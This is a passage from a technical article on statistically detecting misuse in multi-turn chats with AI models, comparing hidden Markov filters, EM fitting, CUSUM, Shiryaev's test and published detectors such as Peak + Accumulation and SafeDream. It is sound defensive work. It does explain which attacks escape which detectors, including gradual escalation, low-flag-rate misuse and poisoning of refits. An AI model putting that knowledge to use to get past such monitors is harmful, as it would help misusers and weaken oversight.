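A company can use the probability only as a score and set the threshold for stopping a conversation from data, so the probability needn't be accurate. Zhang and colleagues describe a method that works with any running score. The company collects malicious conversations and marks the first unsafe reply in each. It then chooses the least strict threshold that would have stopped enough of them before that reply reached the user. With 99 conversations and a target of 95%, it must stop at least 95 in time.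 A new malicious conversation will then be stopped in time with probability at least 95%, averaged over the random choice of the 99. This guarantee holds even if the hidden Markov model is wrong, but it requires new attacks to resemble the collected ones, so that every order of the old and new conversations is equally likely. The method doesn't limit false alarms, so a company with a poor score may have to stop almost everyone to meet the target.

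### Live blocking and later review

Filtering uses only the flags up to the current turn, so it is the right calculation for deciding whether to show the next reply. If the flag covers both the message and the reply, the company has to generate the reply, update the probability and then release or withhold the text. Zhang and colleagues also describe a version that scores the user's message before the model answers. This avoids generating a reply that nobody will see, but loses any evidence the reply would have provided.

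Someone reviewing the conversation afterwards can use **smoothing**, which computes the probability of the risky state on each turn from all the flags, including later ones. Smoothing multiplies the filtered odds for a turn by a further likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the later flags if that turn was risky divided by their probability if it was ordinary. In the example, the filtered odds for turn 3 were 0.293. The five later flags are about 15 times as probable if turn 3 was risky, so the smoothed odds are 4.39 and the probability is 0.81.

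The smoothed probabilities for the whole conversation are 0.08, 0.36, 0.81, 0.87, 0.97, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.97. With a cutoff of one half, the risky spell starts at turn 3, whereas the filtered probability first exceeded the cutoff at turn 5. The two calculations agree on the last turn because there are no later flags. Smoothing therefore doesn't help with decisions about the present turn, but a reviewer can use it to choose where to start reading or to find earlier replies that may have given harmful help.

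Later evidence can also clear a user. *Casino HMM*, a tutorial for the Dynamax software library, models a gambler who sometimes swaps a fair die for a loaded one that comes up six half the time. A six triples the odds that the die is loaded, and any other number multiplies them by 0.6. The filtered probability jumps at a single six, but the smoothed probability rises much less when the following rolls look fair. Similarly, a single flagged message in the middle of a long benign conversation may look alarming when it arrives but trivial to a reviewer who reads the whole conversation.

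A reviewer might instead want the single most probable sequence of states. The Viterbi algorithm finds it with a recursion similar to the forward algorithm's, but Jurafsky and Martin explain that it takes the maximum over earlier paths instead of the sum. It also records which earlier state gave each maximum so that it can trace the best path back from the end. In the eight-turn example, the most probable path is ordinary for two turns and risky for the remaining six. This path provides a clear timeline for a case file, but it has only 44% of the total probability. The next most probable path, in which the risky state starts one turn earlier, has 27%. The best path alone doesn't show an investigator how uncertain the starting point is.

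Murphy, in *Markov and hidden Markov models*, used all three methods to label 300 simulated rolls from the dishonest casino as fair or loaded. The filter mislabeled 71 rolls, the Viterbi path 60 and smoothing 49. This is one simulated run with known parameters, so the exact numbers don't carry over to chat. Smoothing should still usually make the fewest errors, because labeling each step by its more probable state minimizes the expected number of wrong labels, while Viterbi maximizes the chance that the entire path is right.

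Murphy also describes a compromise, fixed-lag smoothing, which waits a set number of steps before estimating the state. With a lag of two turns, the company would estimate the state on turn 3 after seeing the flag on turn 5. The probability for turn 3 would then rise from 0.227 to 0.53. This is little help for blocking, since the reply on turn 3 has already gone out and the filter has already used the same two flags to estimate the risk on turn 5 at 0.618. Fixed-lag smoothing suits slower decisions, such as whether to send an account to a human reviewer.

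The choice between filtered and smoothed probabilities also matters when a company tests its detector on old conversations. Standard software returns both, and the smoothed ones will look more accurate and appear to catch misuse sooner. In the example, they put the start of misuse two turns earlier, using flags that a live system would not yet have had. To measure recall or detection delay, the company has to replay each conversation turn by turn and use only the filtered probability.

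## Fitting the model with the EM algorithm

The filter has five parameters, and the values used so far are invented. A company would have to estimate the parameters from its own logs, usually by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the recorded flags most probable.

Estimating the parameters would be easy if the logs also contained the hidden states. The flag rate for risky turns would be the fraction of risky turns that were flagged, and the other parameters would be similar ratios. Bartolucci and colleagues show in their 2010 overview that the log-likelihood would then split into three sums, for the initial probabilities, the transition probabilities and the flag rates, and that each could be maximized separately.

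When the states are unseen, the probability of a conversation of T turns is a sum over 2ᵀ possible state sequences. The log-likelihood contains the logarithm of that sum, which does not separate into simpler terms, so no simple formula gives the parameter values that maximize it. To estimate the flag rates, the company would need to know which turns were risky, which it could not work out without the flag rates.

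The EM algorithm gets around this by starting from a guess. In the expectation step, it uses the current parameters to compute the probability of each state on each turn. In the maximization step, it re-estimates the parameters by counting each turn as partly ordinary and partly risky. It then repeats both steps with the new values. For hidden Markov models, this is also called the Baum–Welch algorithm.

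### The two steps

The forward recursion supplies αₜ(i), the joint probability of the first t flags and of state i on turn t. The expectation step also needs the evidence from later flags. Let βₜ(i) be the probability of all the flags after turn t if turn t is in state i. There are no flags after the last turn, so β_T(i) = 1 for both states, and a backward recursion gives the earlier values:

βₜ(i) = a(i,O)·b(yₜ₊₁|O)·βₜ₊₁(O) + a(i,R)·b(yₜ₊₁|R)·βₜ₊₁(R).

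If P is the total probability of the conversation's flags, the probability of state i on turn t given all of them is

γₜ(i) = αₜ(i)·βₜ(i) / P.

For the risky state, this is the smoothed probability that a reviewer would use. The probability that the user was in state i on turn t − 1 and in state j on turn t is

ξₜ(i,j) = αₜ₋₁(i)·a(i,j)·b(yₜ|j)·βₜ(j) / P.

The maximization step adds these probabilities up over all N conversations, with n as the number of the conversation:

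- π(i) = Σₙ γₙ,₁(i) / N
- a(i,j) = Σₙ Σₜ ξₙ,ₜ(i,j) / Σₙ Σₜ γₙ,ₜ₋₁(i), with t running from 2 to the last turn
- b(1|i) = Σₙ Σₜ γₙ,ₜ(i)·yₙ,ₜ / Σₙ Σₜ γₙ,ₜ(i)

The last formula is the expected number of flagged turns in state i divided by the expected number of turns in state i. The company must add up the numerators and denominators separately over all conversations before dividing. If it averaged the flag rates of individual conversations instead, a conversation that almost certainly contains no risky turns would count as much as one full of them.

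Conversations with the same string of flags give the same probabilities, so the algorithm can process each distinct string once and multiply the result by the number of times the string occurs. A million three-turn conversations would need only eight passes. Longer conversations have many more possible strings, but a large share of these conversations will have no flags.

To keep numbers from rounding to zero over long histories, the algorithm divides the forward values by Zₜ on each turn, as the filter does. It also divides the backward value βₜ by the product of all later Z values, so the smoothed probability is the filtered probability times the rescaled βₜ.

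The likelihood never falls from one round of EM to the next. In their software guide, Bartolucci and colleagues stop the algorithm when the relative change in the log-likelihood drops below a chosen tolerance.

### One round on three flags

Suppose a single conversation has the flags 0 1 1, and the running example's parameters are the starting guess. If turn 2 is risky, the probability of the flag on turn 3 is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.3825. If turn 2 is ordinary, it is 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 0.057. One more step back gives the values for turn 1.

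| Turn | Flag | β, ordinary | β, risky | Filtered probability | Smoothed probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0059 | 0.1455 | 0.006 | 0.137 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.0570 | 0.3825 | 0.175 | 0.588 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.642 | 0.642 |

The expected number of risky turns is 0.137 + 0.588 + 0.642 = 1.367. Of these, 0.588 + 0.642 = 1.230 are flagged, so the new risky flag rate is 1.230/1.367, or 0.90. The other parameters also change a lot:

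| Parameter | Before | After one round |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the first turn is risky | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| Transition probability, ordinary to risky | 0.02 | 0.40 |
| Transition probability, risky to ordinary | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Flag rate in the ordinary state | 0.05 | 0.47 |
| Flag rate in the risky state | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The probability of the flags 0 1 1 rises from 0.0064 to 0.24. It could reach 1 in a model where every user starts out ordinary, never gets a flag while ordinary, always turns risky on turn 2, and gets a flag on every risky turn. That model would fit this conversation perfectly but would be useless for other conversations.

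Pooling conversations prevents this. Suppose the company adds 99 conversations of three turns with no flags. Under the starting parameters, each has an expected 0.036 risky turns, all of them unflagged. With the first conversation included, the expected total is about 4.97 risky turns, of which 1.23 are flagged, so the risky flag rate becomes 0.25 instead of 0.90. A hundred conversations are still far too few, but the estimate no longer depends on a single user.

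### When flags cannot determine the parameters

If two different sets of parameters gave exactly the same probabilities for every string of flags, no number of conversations could show which set was right. Parameters are identifiable if this cannot happen. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009), in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, gave a new proof that hidden Markov models are identifiable for almost all parameter values. They also showed that 2r − 1 consecutive observations are enough for a model with r hidden states and yes-or-no observations, which means conversations of three turns for a two-state model and five turns for a three-state model.

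The proof for two states uses the fact that the three flags are independent once the state of the middle turn is known. The table of frequencies for the eight possible strings is therefore a mixture of two simple tables, one for each state of that turn. A theorem by the mathematician Joseph Kruskal implies that such a mixture can be separated in only one way, except in special cases. Two turns are not enough, because their four possible strings give only three independent frequencies. Allman and colleagues assume that the shares of the states are already stable at the first turn. This isn't true of the running example, but with two states the same argument works when the first turn has its own probability.

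One special case is a pair of states with equal flag rates. If both rates were 0.05, the string 0 1 1 would have probability 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.0024, whatever the transition probabilities were. The flags would then give no information about when users change state. The algorithm also never separates the two states if its starting values are identical for both, because every round keeps them identical.

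The order of the states is arbitrary, so the likelihood always has two equally high peaks, one for each order. This causes trouble only if several fits are averaged without first matching up their states. For example, averaging the flag rates (0.05, 0.40) and (0.40, 0.05) gives 0.225 for both states, which is wrong for both.

The likelihood can also have lower peaks, and the EM algorithm may stop at one of them. In one solution, the second state might be long-lasting and moderately flagged, as when a conversation stays on a sensitive subject. In another, it might be brief and heavily flagged, as when a user rewords a refused request. The usual precaution is to run the algorithm from many random starting points and keep the fit with the highest likelihood. But that fit reflects whatever pattern best explains the flags, so a better search does not make the second state more likely to represent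 misuse.

A model can also be identifiable in theory but need an impractical amount of data. Abraham, Gassiat and Naulet (2021), in *Fundamental limits for learning hidden Markov model parameters*, studied what happens to two-state models near the special cases. They found that the number of observations needed to estimate the flag rates to a given accuracy grows, in the worst case, in proportion to

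1 / (δ²·ε⁴·ζ⁴),

where δ is the smaller of the two probabilities of changing state, ε measures how much the present state affects the next one, and ζ measures the gap between the flag rates. Halving the gap multiplies the data needed by 16. Lowering the transition probability from ordinary to risky from 0.02 to a more realistic 0.0002 multiplies it by 10,000. If the company could see the states, the same change would multiply it by only about 100, because risky turns would be about a hundred times rarer. Not knowing which turns are risky is therefore especially costly when few of them are.

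Abraham and colleagues analyzed one long sequence rather than many short ones. However, they showed that nearly optimal estimates can be built from the frequencies of blocks of three consecutive observations, so their result should roughly carry over to pooled conversations. Earlier researchers had seen the EM algorithm behave badly when the two states produced similar observations. Abraham and colleagues think this is mainly because the parameters are almost unlearnable in that case. If so, using a different algorithm would not solve the problem.

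### A second state for something other than misuse

All of this assumes that there are two kinds of turn and that one of them is misuse. Turns in real traffic differ in many ways, and most of these differences are far more common than misuse.

Suppose that 100 in a million conversations are misuse, and that every conversation has 20 turns. Suppose also that the flag rate per turn is 0.40 in misuse, 0.15 in 50,000 conversations about fiction writing or computer security, and 0.03 in the rest. Misuse then produces 800 flags, fiction and security produce 150,000, and the rest produce about 570,000.

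A two-state model fitted to these flags will use its second state for fiction and security conversations, because this improves the likelihood far more than using it for the 100 misuse conversations would. Even if all the misuse conversations ended up in that state too, they would raise its flag rate only from 0.1500 to 0.1505, and about one in 500 conversations in the "risky" state would be misuse. Collecting ten million conversations would not help, since the proportions would stay the same.

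The company could add a third state and hope that it captures the misuse. To decide whether another state is worthwhile, statisticians often use the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion:

AIC = −2ℓ + 2p and BIC = −2ℓ + p·log(N),

where ℓ is the highest log-likelihood the model reaches and p is its number of parameters. They choose the model with the lowest value. A third state raises the number of parameters from 5 to 11. With a million conversations, BIC accepts it if the log-likelihood improves by more than about 41 in total, or 0.00004 per conversation. Almost any real pattern in the traffic would meet that standard.

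Pohle, Langrock and colleagues (2017), in *Selecting the Number of States in Hidden Markov Models*, tested how these criteria behave when the model is slightly wrong. They simulated data that always had two states, but in seven scenarios they broke one of the model's assumptions or added outliers. They fitted ordinary models with two to five states, using 150 random starting points for each fit. In 100 data sets where the model was correct, BIC chose two states every time, but AIC did only 37% of the time. When observations within a state depended on each other, which violates local independence, BIC chose three states in 95% of the data sets and AIC always chose four or five. When individuals differed from each other within a state, BIC still chose two states 79% of the time, and AIC 3%.

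Pohle and colleagues say the extra states "mop up" structure that the model leaves out. Their simulations used continuous measurements, like the distances an animal moves between observations, and some of the violations were strong, so the percentages don't apply to flags. But flags within a conversation also depend on each other, and users differ, so a model fitted to chats will probably err in the same direction.

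Theory suggests that large data sets make this worse. *Finite mixture models do not reliably learn the number of components* (2020) studies models that divide data into groups without a time order. It proves that if such a model is even slightly misspecified, the estimated probability of any particular number of groups goes to zero as the data grow. This is unsurprising, as *Penalized estimation in high-dimensional hidden Markov models with state-specific graphical models* (2012) explains, because when no candidate model is exactly right, the fit approaches the one whose probabilities are closest to those of the data. That model may not have the scientifically correct number of states.

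As *Model Order Selection for Overparameterized Hidden Markov Models* (2026) notes, surplus states also make a model's parameters unidentifiable, which undermines the usual justification for criteria like AIC and BIC.

Some methods avoid surplus states, but they could also remove the misuse state. The integrated completed likelihood, a criterion that favors clearly separated states, chose two states in all of Pohle and colleagues' data sets with dependent observations. But it can merge real states whose observations overlap, and with one yes-or-no flag per turn, they always overlap heavily. *Improved order selection method for hidden Markov models* (2024) penalizes states that are almost never occupied to remove "virtually empty states", but a correct misuse state would also be nearly empty.

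The company can also choose the number of states by held-out prediction, fitting each model to part of its data and comparing how well the models predict the flags in the rest. In large samples this is equivalent to AIC, which chose too many states most often in the simulations. A model with more states may predict flags better, but the company wants to predict misuse, so it would do better to compare the models on held-out conversations that people have read and labelled. All conversations from one account should go on the same side of the split, or the test will partly measure how well the model fits accounts already in its training data.

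### Adding labelled conversations

Labels can also help fit the model. If reviewers mark the risky turns in a set of misuse conversations, the company can estimate the risky flag rate by counting how many of those turns were flagged. About 370 risky turns are enough to estimate a rate near 0.40 to within 0.05, if the flags are independent. Turns from the same conversation tend to be alike, so the company should draw the turns from many users. The EM algorithm can then skip the update for this rate in the maximization step, which keeps it fixed, and estimate the other parameters from ordinary traffic.

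Marking individual turns takes work, and many existing datasets have only one label per conversation. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* describes some datasets in which a label of 1 means only that malicious intent was present at some point. If the company counted every turn of such a conversation as risky, it would underestimate the flag rate for the risky state. For example, with 8 ordinary turns at a rate of 0.05 followed by 12 risky ones at 0.40, the average is 0.26. In a model where users cannot leave the risky state, a misuse label means that the last turn is risky, so the company can set β_T(O) to 0 instead of 1 and let the algorithm estimate when the risky spell began.

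Holding the risky state's flag rate fixed doesn't stop the model from using that state for the wrong conversations. In the invented traffic above, fiction and security conversations have a flag rate of 0.15. A model whose only flag rates are 0.03 and 0.40 can match this average by treating about a third of their turns as risky. It would then put 1.6% of all turns in the risky state, when the true share is 0.01%. The company could give these conversations their own state, but it would need labelled examples of them too.

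A more flexible approach is to fit labelled and unlabelled data together, but a few hundred labelled conversations have almost no influence next to a million unlabelled ones. *Incorporating sparse labels into hidden Markov models using weighted likelihoods improves accuracy* (Sidrow, Heckman and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same problem in recordings of killer whales. The study had depth data on 2,169 dives, but drone videos showed what the whale was doing in only 106. It gives each unlabelled observation a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 gives the standard fit and 0 ignores the unlabelled observations.

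They tested each version on labelled dives whose labels they had not used for fitting. A weight of 0.049, which gave the labelled and unlabelled dives roughly equal influence, worked best overall at telling resting, travelling and foraging apart. Ignoring the unlabelled dives worked better than giving them full weight. In a second study, on whether a dive ended with a caught fish, an intermediate weight was again best, but full weight did better than a weight close to zero. A company therefore can't know in advance how much its unlabelled traffic will help, and has to choose the weight by testing, which needs a reasonable number of labels. The second study had only seven successful hunts and 19 unsuccessful ones to test on, and Sidrow and colleagues warn that so few labels can make such tests unreliable.

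The second study also had two unlabelled states, one for quiet swimming near the bottom of a dive and one for chasing prey. When the unlabelled data had full weight, the model separated the two states clearly, but the "quiet" state had more vigorous movement than the "chase" state. If only misuse were labelled, a chat model could make the same kind of mistake with its other states.

If its labels cover whole conversations, the company can multiply each unlabelled conversation's contribution to the re-estimation formulas by the weight. With 500 labelled conversations and a million unlabelled ones, a weight of 0.0005 would balance the two. But if half of the labelled conversations are misuse, misuse makes up about a quarter of the weighted data, and the estimated probabilities of starting or becoming risky will be far too high. The labelled data should therefore determine only the flag rates,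 while the initial and transition probabilities should reflect ordinary traffic. To check these probabilities, the company has to read a random sample of conversations. If one conversation in 10,000 is misuse, a sample of 100,000 would contain about ten cases, which is enough to estimate the base rate with a standard error of roughly 30% of its value.

The labelled misuse also has to resemble real misuse. Much of it will probably come from red-teaming, in which people attack a model at the company's request to find its weaknesses. Red-teamers may be more explicit or more persistent than real users, or more skilled at avoiding the classifier. Suppose their turns have a flag rate of 0.40 but those of real misusers have a rate of only 0.15, against 0.05 for ordinary users. With the red-team rate, the likelihood ratios are again 8 and 0.63, so the average change in the log-odds per turn of real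 misuse, before allowing for transitions, is

0.15 × ln 8 + 0.85 × ln 0.63 ≈ −0.08.

The filter would, on average, treat real misuse as evidence against misuse. With the correct rates, the same turns would add about 0.07. The sign changes at a real flag rate of about 0.18, so an error in this one parameter can make the detector worse than no detector at finding people who misuse the AI.

Confirmed cases of real misuse are a better source, but if the company found them because of their flags, their flag rate will also be too high. The company can reduce this bias by including cases it found in other ways, such as outside tips or links to previously banned accounts. It also has to repeat the work whenever the classifier changes, and users who want to mislead the detector can try to influence each new fit to live traffic.

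## Other ways to add up flags

The filter has five parameters, and a wrong value for the risky flag rate can make it count evidence of misuse as evidence against misuse. Simpler scores need fewer parameters. A running average of the flags needs none, and the cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) needs only the two flag rates.

### A running average and a cumulative sum

The running average is the share of turns flagged so far. CUSUM adds the logarithm of each turn's likelihood ratio to a running total and restarts at zero whenever the total turns negative:

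Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ln[b(yₜ|R)/b(yₜ|O)]), with W₀ = 0.

With the running example's flag rates of 0.05 and 0.40, a flag adds ln 8, or 2.08, and an unflagged turn subtracts 0.46. The table applies both scores to the same eight flags as before. Its last column is for a version of the filter, discussed below, in which users never leave the risky state.

| Turn | Flag | Running average | CUSUM | Filter without return |
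|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.017 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 2.08 | 0.232 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.25 | 1.62 | 0.172 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.40 | 3.70 | 0.650 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.50 | 5.78 | 0.939 |
| 7 | 0 | 0.43 | 5.32 | 0.908 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.50 | 7.40 | 0.988 |

The average ends at 0.5 and does not grow when flags continue at the same rate. Two flags in four turns and twenty flags in forty both give 0.5. If the flags are independent, two in four are about 25 times as probable in the risky state as in the ordinary one, while twenty in forty are more than 100 trillion times as probable. The average loses most of this evidence because it ignores the number of turns.

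An exponentially weighted average, Zₜ = λyₜ + (1 − λ)Zₜ₋₁, gives recent flags more weight. With λ = 0.2, it also ends at 0.50 on these flags. It responds faster than the plain average when a user's behavior changes late in a conversation, but it still cannot exceed 1.

CUSUM's total is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio over all the turns on which misuse could have started. Here the ratio is largest for a start on turn 3, and the flags since then are about 1,600 (e^7.40) times as probable if misuse began on that turn as if it never began. Restarting at zero discards everything before that starting point, so a long clean record does not offset later flags.

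The CUSUM total has no upper limit, and the method does not allow for users who go back to ordinary requests. After twenty flags in a row the total is 41.6, and it takes about 90 unflagged turns to return to zero. The filter's probability would drop below one half after five unflagged turns. This difference matters if a company wants to know whether a user is still risky, but not if it acts the first time the total crosses a threshold.

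### Expected evidence per turn

The average amount that a risky turn adds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(R‖O) = Σ b(y|R) · ln[b(y|R)/b(y|O)], summed over y = 0 and y = 1.

If risky turns are flagged at a rate of 0.40 and benign turns at 0.05, each risky turn adds on average 0.40 × 2.08 − 0.60 × 0.46, or 0.556 nats of evidence. A nat is the unit of evidence when logarithms are natural. Evidence of 1000 to 1 is ln 1000, or 6.91 nats, so it takes about 12 risky turns to collect.

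An ordinary turn lowers the logarithm by D(O‖R) on average, which is 0.333 nats here. Apart from restarts at zero, CUSUM's total therefore tends to fall while a user is ordinary and rise once the user is risky.

Twelve turns is more than some attacks need. *Peak + Accumulation* reports that Crescendo, a well-known escalation attack, gets most models to comply in under five. Five risky turns supply 2.8 nats of evidence on average, a likelihood ratio of about 16 to 1. If the true flag rate in misuse is 0.15, a risky turn supplies only 0.07 nats, and reaching 1000 to 1 takes 98 turns. If only one conversation in 10,000 is misuse, even a ratio of 1000 to 1 leaves misuse less likely than not.

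A better way of adding up the same flags would not help much. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), an overview of the field, gives a lower limit on delay that the statistician Tze Leung Lai proved. If a test runs for γ turns on average before a false alarm, its average delay in the least favorable case cannot be much below ln γ / D(R‖O) when γ is large. To detect misuse much sooner, a company has to accept more false alarms or get more informative flags.

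### Shiryaev's test as a filter without return

Suppose that users never leave the risky state, so that a(R,O) = 0. Writing ρ for the transition probability from ordinary to risky, the filter's prediction step becomes

qₜ = pₜ₋₁ + ρ·(1 − pₜ₋₁),

and the correction step stays the same. These are the formulas of Shiryaev's test, which the mathematician Albert Shiryaev developed in the early 1960s to detect a permanent change at an unknown time. The test raises an alarm when the probability that the change has already happened reaches a threshold. A constant ρ means that the time of the change has a geometric distribution: each turn on which the user is still ordinary carries the same chance of a change on the next one. In the running example, the first turn has its own probability.

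On the eight flags, Shiryaev's test ends at 0.988, compared with 0.966 for the filter with return. Both cross 0.5 on turn 5 and 0.9 on turn 6, so the choice between them hardly matters for a conversation like this one.

It can matter a great deal in a long conversation with a weak classifier. Ford, James and Molloy (2019), in *On the Informativeness of Measurements in Shiryaev's Bayesian Quickest Change Detection*, show that the test is a hidden Markov filter and then describe a fault in it. Without return, the prediction step raises the probability on every turn. If ordinary observations pull it down too weakly, the probability can climb towards 1 and stay there when nothing has changed. The danger arises when

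D(O‖R) < ln[1/(1 − ρ)].

In simulations with no change in 5,000 observations, the test came to strongly indicate a change when the evidence was weaker than this limit.

With ρ = 0.02, the limit is 0.020 nats. The loose classifier's divergence of 0.333 is far above it. But the strict classifier from the earlier comparison, which flags 0.1% of ordinary turns and 2% of risky ones, has a divergence of only 0.016. If a company used the strict classifier with ρ = 0.02, the probability of misuse would pass one half on turn 50 of a conversation with no flags.

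With the running example's 5% chance of return, the probability in an unflagged conversation levels off at about 0.24. A more realistic ρ of 0.0002 lowers the limit to 0.0002 nats, well below what the strict classifier supplies. CUSUM has no ρ, so it avoids the problem entirely, and its total would stay at zero.

### What is optimal about each test

Shiryaev's test has the shortest average delay of all tests whose probability of a false alarm is at most a chosen level α. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, set out the conditions for this theorem:

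- The time of the change has a geometric distribution with known ρ.
- The observations are independent once the time of the change is known.
- Their distributions before and after the change are known, and the change is permanent.

A threshold of 1 − α keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below α. The rule is optimal only if that probability equals α exactly, which *Quickest Change-Point Detection* (2013) describes as rarely possible. With yes-or-no flags the probability moves in jumps, so a company will usually have to accept a probability close to α.

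The theorem also defines a false alarm as one raised before the user turns risky, and it averages the false alarm probability over a model in which every user eventually turns risky if the conversation lasts long enough. If most users never do, an α of 10% does not guarantee that at most 10% of benign conversations set off the alarm.

CUSUM does not need a distribution for the time of the change. E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for industrial quality control without proving that it was optimal. Gary Lorden provided the first optimality result in 1971, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. He measured a test by its worst-case average delay over all possible times of change and all possible sequences of earlier observations. He showed that CUSUM comes close to the shortest such delay when false alarms are very rare. George Moustakides later proved that CUSUM achieves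 the shortest delay exactly, for any required average time before a false alarm. These proofs assume independent observations with known distributions and a permanent change.

A threshold of ln γ guarantees an average of at least γ ordinary turns before a false alarm. At 6.91, which guarantees 1,000 turns, CUSUM raises the alarm on turn 8 of the example. A company will care more about the share of benign conversations that set off the alarm. For conversations of N ordinary turns and a threshold of b, this share is at most N·e^(−b), because there are N possible starting turns and the likelihood ratio counted from each has at most an e^(−b) chance of ever reaching e^b. For 40 turns and a threshold of 6.91, the limit is 4%. To lower this limit to 0.1%, the company needs a threshold of 10.6, which takes about 19 risky turns to reach.

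Halme and Koivunen compared the tests on simulated data in which the average of a noisy signal rose by half a standard deviation. They set every threshold so that a false alarm came after 1,000 observations on average. CUSUM had the shortest worst-case delay, but Shiryaev's test was faster for many later changes. All the tests were slowest when the change came at the first observation, because their scores were then furthest from the threshold. In chat, a change at the first observation corresponds to a user who has a harmful purpose from the first message. Shiryaev's test and the filter can allow for such users by starting with a higher probability that the purpose is harmful, but this causes more false alarms early on.

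The hardest assumption to meet is that the flag rates are known. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) studies versions of CUSUM for distributions known only to lie within some range. These versions take longer to detect a change, in return for protection across that range. A company could design the test for the lowest flag rate it wants to catch. If it chooses 0.15 instead of 0.40, a flag adds 1.10 and an unflagged turn subtracts 0.11. Misuse with a flag rate of 0.40 then takes about 19 turns, instead of 12, to reach 6.91. But misuse with a flag rate of 0.15 now raises the total on average instead of lowering it.

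### Peak plus accumulation

*Peak + Accumulation*, by J. Alex Corll, describes a score for security software that sits between an application and a language model and has to decide within microseconds. The software searches each user message for suspicious phrases in several categories. Each category has a weight, such as 0.5 for phrases that give the model a new role and 0.3 for phrases that probe whether it will bypass its rules. A turn's score is the sum of the weights of the categories it matches, capped at 1.

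Corll first considered a weighted average in which later turns count for more. If the turns have scores sᵢ and weights wᵢ, the average is Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ. When every turn has the same score s, the average is s·Σwᵢ / Σwᵢ = s, however many turns there are. No weighted average can exceed the largest score in it. If the alarm threshold is 0.7, a user whose every message scores 0.5 can continue indefinitely without triggering it. Corll wrote nine attacks by hand to test this. Five of them had suspicious phrases in every user turn but averaged only 0.3 to 0.5.

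His alternative is

score = peak + 0.45·m + 0.15·(c − 1) + bonuses, limited to the range 0 to 1,

where the peak is the highest score of any turn, m is the share of turns with a match, and c is the number of different categories matched. If there are no matches, the category term is zero. One bonus adds 0.2 when scores rise over at least three consecutive turns. Another adds 0.7 when the user repeats nearly the same message several times. The software blocks the request at 0.7. Four turns of 0.5 in the same category score 0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95, while a single match of 0.3 on the last of four turns scores only 0.41. If each flag in the running example were a match of 0.5 in one category, the score would reach 0.725 on turn 6 and the software would block the request there.

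The formula does not fully solve the problem that Corll identified. The share m is itself an average and cannot exceed 1, so twenty matches in twenty turns score the same as four in four. Harmless turns also lower m. With matches of 0.3 in a single category and no bonus, m must be at least 0.89 to reach the threshold, so one harmless turn in eight keeps the score below it. CUSUM's total would keep growing in both cases.

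Corll tested the formula on 588 attacks and 10,066 benign conversations. It caught 534 attacks, a recall of 90.8%, and raised false alarms on 121 benign conversations, or 1.20%. Nearly all of the benign conversations came from WildChat, and many of the false alarms were on role-play and creative writing.

The false-alarm rate is fairly good evidence about ordinary users, although Corll left out any WildChat conversation with a message marked as toxic. The recall is much weaker evidence. Apart from the nine handwritten attacks, he assembled the attack conversations from sentences in single adversarial prompts, and he chose sentences that fit the categories his software looks for, which partly explains the high recall. He describes the final test data as separate from the data used for tuning, but the chart of his tuning results gives the same 588 attacks and 10,066 benign conversations, so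 he may have chosen settings that suit the test.

The two collections with zero recall were SafeMTData, which contains escalating attacks, and a set of social engineering attempts. Corll left both out of his main results because phrase matching cannot detect a conversation's gradual change of topic.

### When no turn is flagged

No other formula could have distinguished those attacks from unflagged benign conversations of the same length, because both produce the same string of zeros. If a company wants an alarm on an unflagged eight-turn misuse conversation, it must also accept one on every unflagged eight-turn benign conversation. These make up 66% of all eight-turn benign conversations with the loose classifier and 99% with the strict one.

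An absence of flags could be informative if misuse produced fewer flags than ordinary use. A user who carefully avoids sensitive words might produce few flags, but so would someone asking for recipes.

The classifier's scores may differ even when its flags are the same, so a company can add up the scores, or another graded measure of risk, instead of the flags.

### Adding up graded scores

*SafeDream* (Yan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applied CUSUM to scores based on the activations of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Activations are the numbers a model computes while processing text. Before each reply, the system reads the activations in one layer, measures them along five directions associated with refusal, and feeds the results to a small network that gives a risk score between 0 and 1. The system then converts the score to log-odds, subtracts the average for benign conversations, and adds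 the difference to a CUSUM total.

When the total is high but still below the threshold, a second network simulates several continuations, some with messages from attacks and others with benign messages. If the attack continuations increase the total much more than the benign ones do, the system raises an early alarm.

On three collections of multi-turn attacks, SafeDream's alarm came on average 1.06 to 1.20 turns before the model complied, with false-alarm rates between 6.6% and 8.0%. On SafeMTData, one of these collections, SafeDream caught 89.7% of the attacks, while Corll's phrases caught none. The improvement must come mainly from the input, since no way of adding up Corll's matches could have found those attacks.

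The comparison makes SafeDream look somewhat better than it is. Yan and colleagues had GPT-4o write the benign conversations on the same topics as the attacks and replaced any that a safety classifier flagged, so they are tidier than real ones. The warning time also depends on what counts as compliance. The main results use the first reply that at least two of three classifiers labeled harmful. If one classifier is enough, the alarm on the largest collection comes 1.53 turns too late on average.

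Yan and colleagues also removed parts of the system one at a time and tested it on the largest collection:

| Version | Recall | False-alarm rate | Turns of warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.7% | 7.9% | 1.11 |
| Without CUSUM | 93.8% | 13.8% | 1.49 |
| Without simulated continuations | 75.4% | 10.2% | 0.53 |

Without CUSUM, the system raised more false alarms but caught more attacks and gave earlier warning. Yan and colleagues conclude that CUSUM is essential for suppressing false alarms. But lowering an alarm threshold would be expected to have the same three effects, so the experiment does not show that CUSUM improves detection at a given false-alarm rate. To show that, they would have had to compare the two versions with thresholds set to give equal false-alarm rates.

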